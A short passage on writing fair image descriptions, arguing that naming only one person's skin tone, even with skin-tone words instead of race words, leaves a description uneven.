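Replacing race words with skin-tone words would not by itself make descriptions more equal, even if skin-tone words turned out to be less loaded. Like the uneven description of the two women, "A woman with dark brown skin holds the wheel while another woman turns a spanner" marks only one of them. To make the description equal, the writer also has to give the white woman's skin tone.
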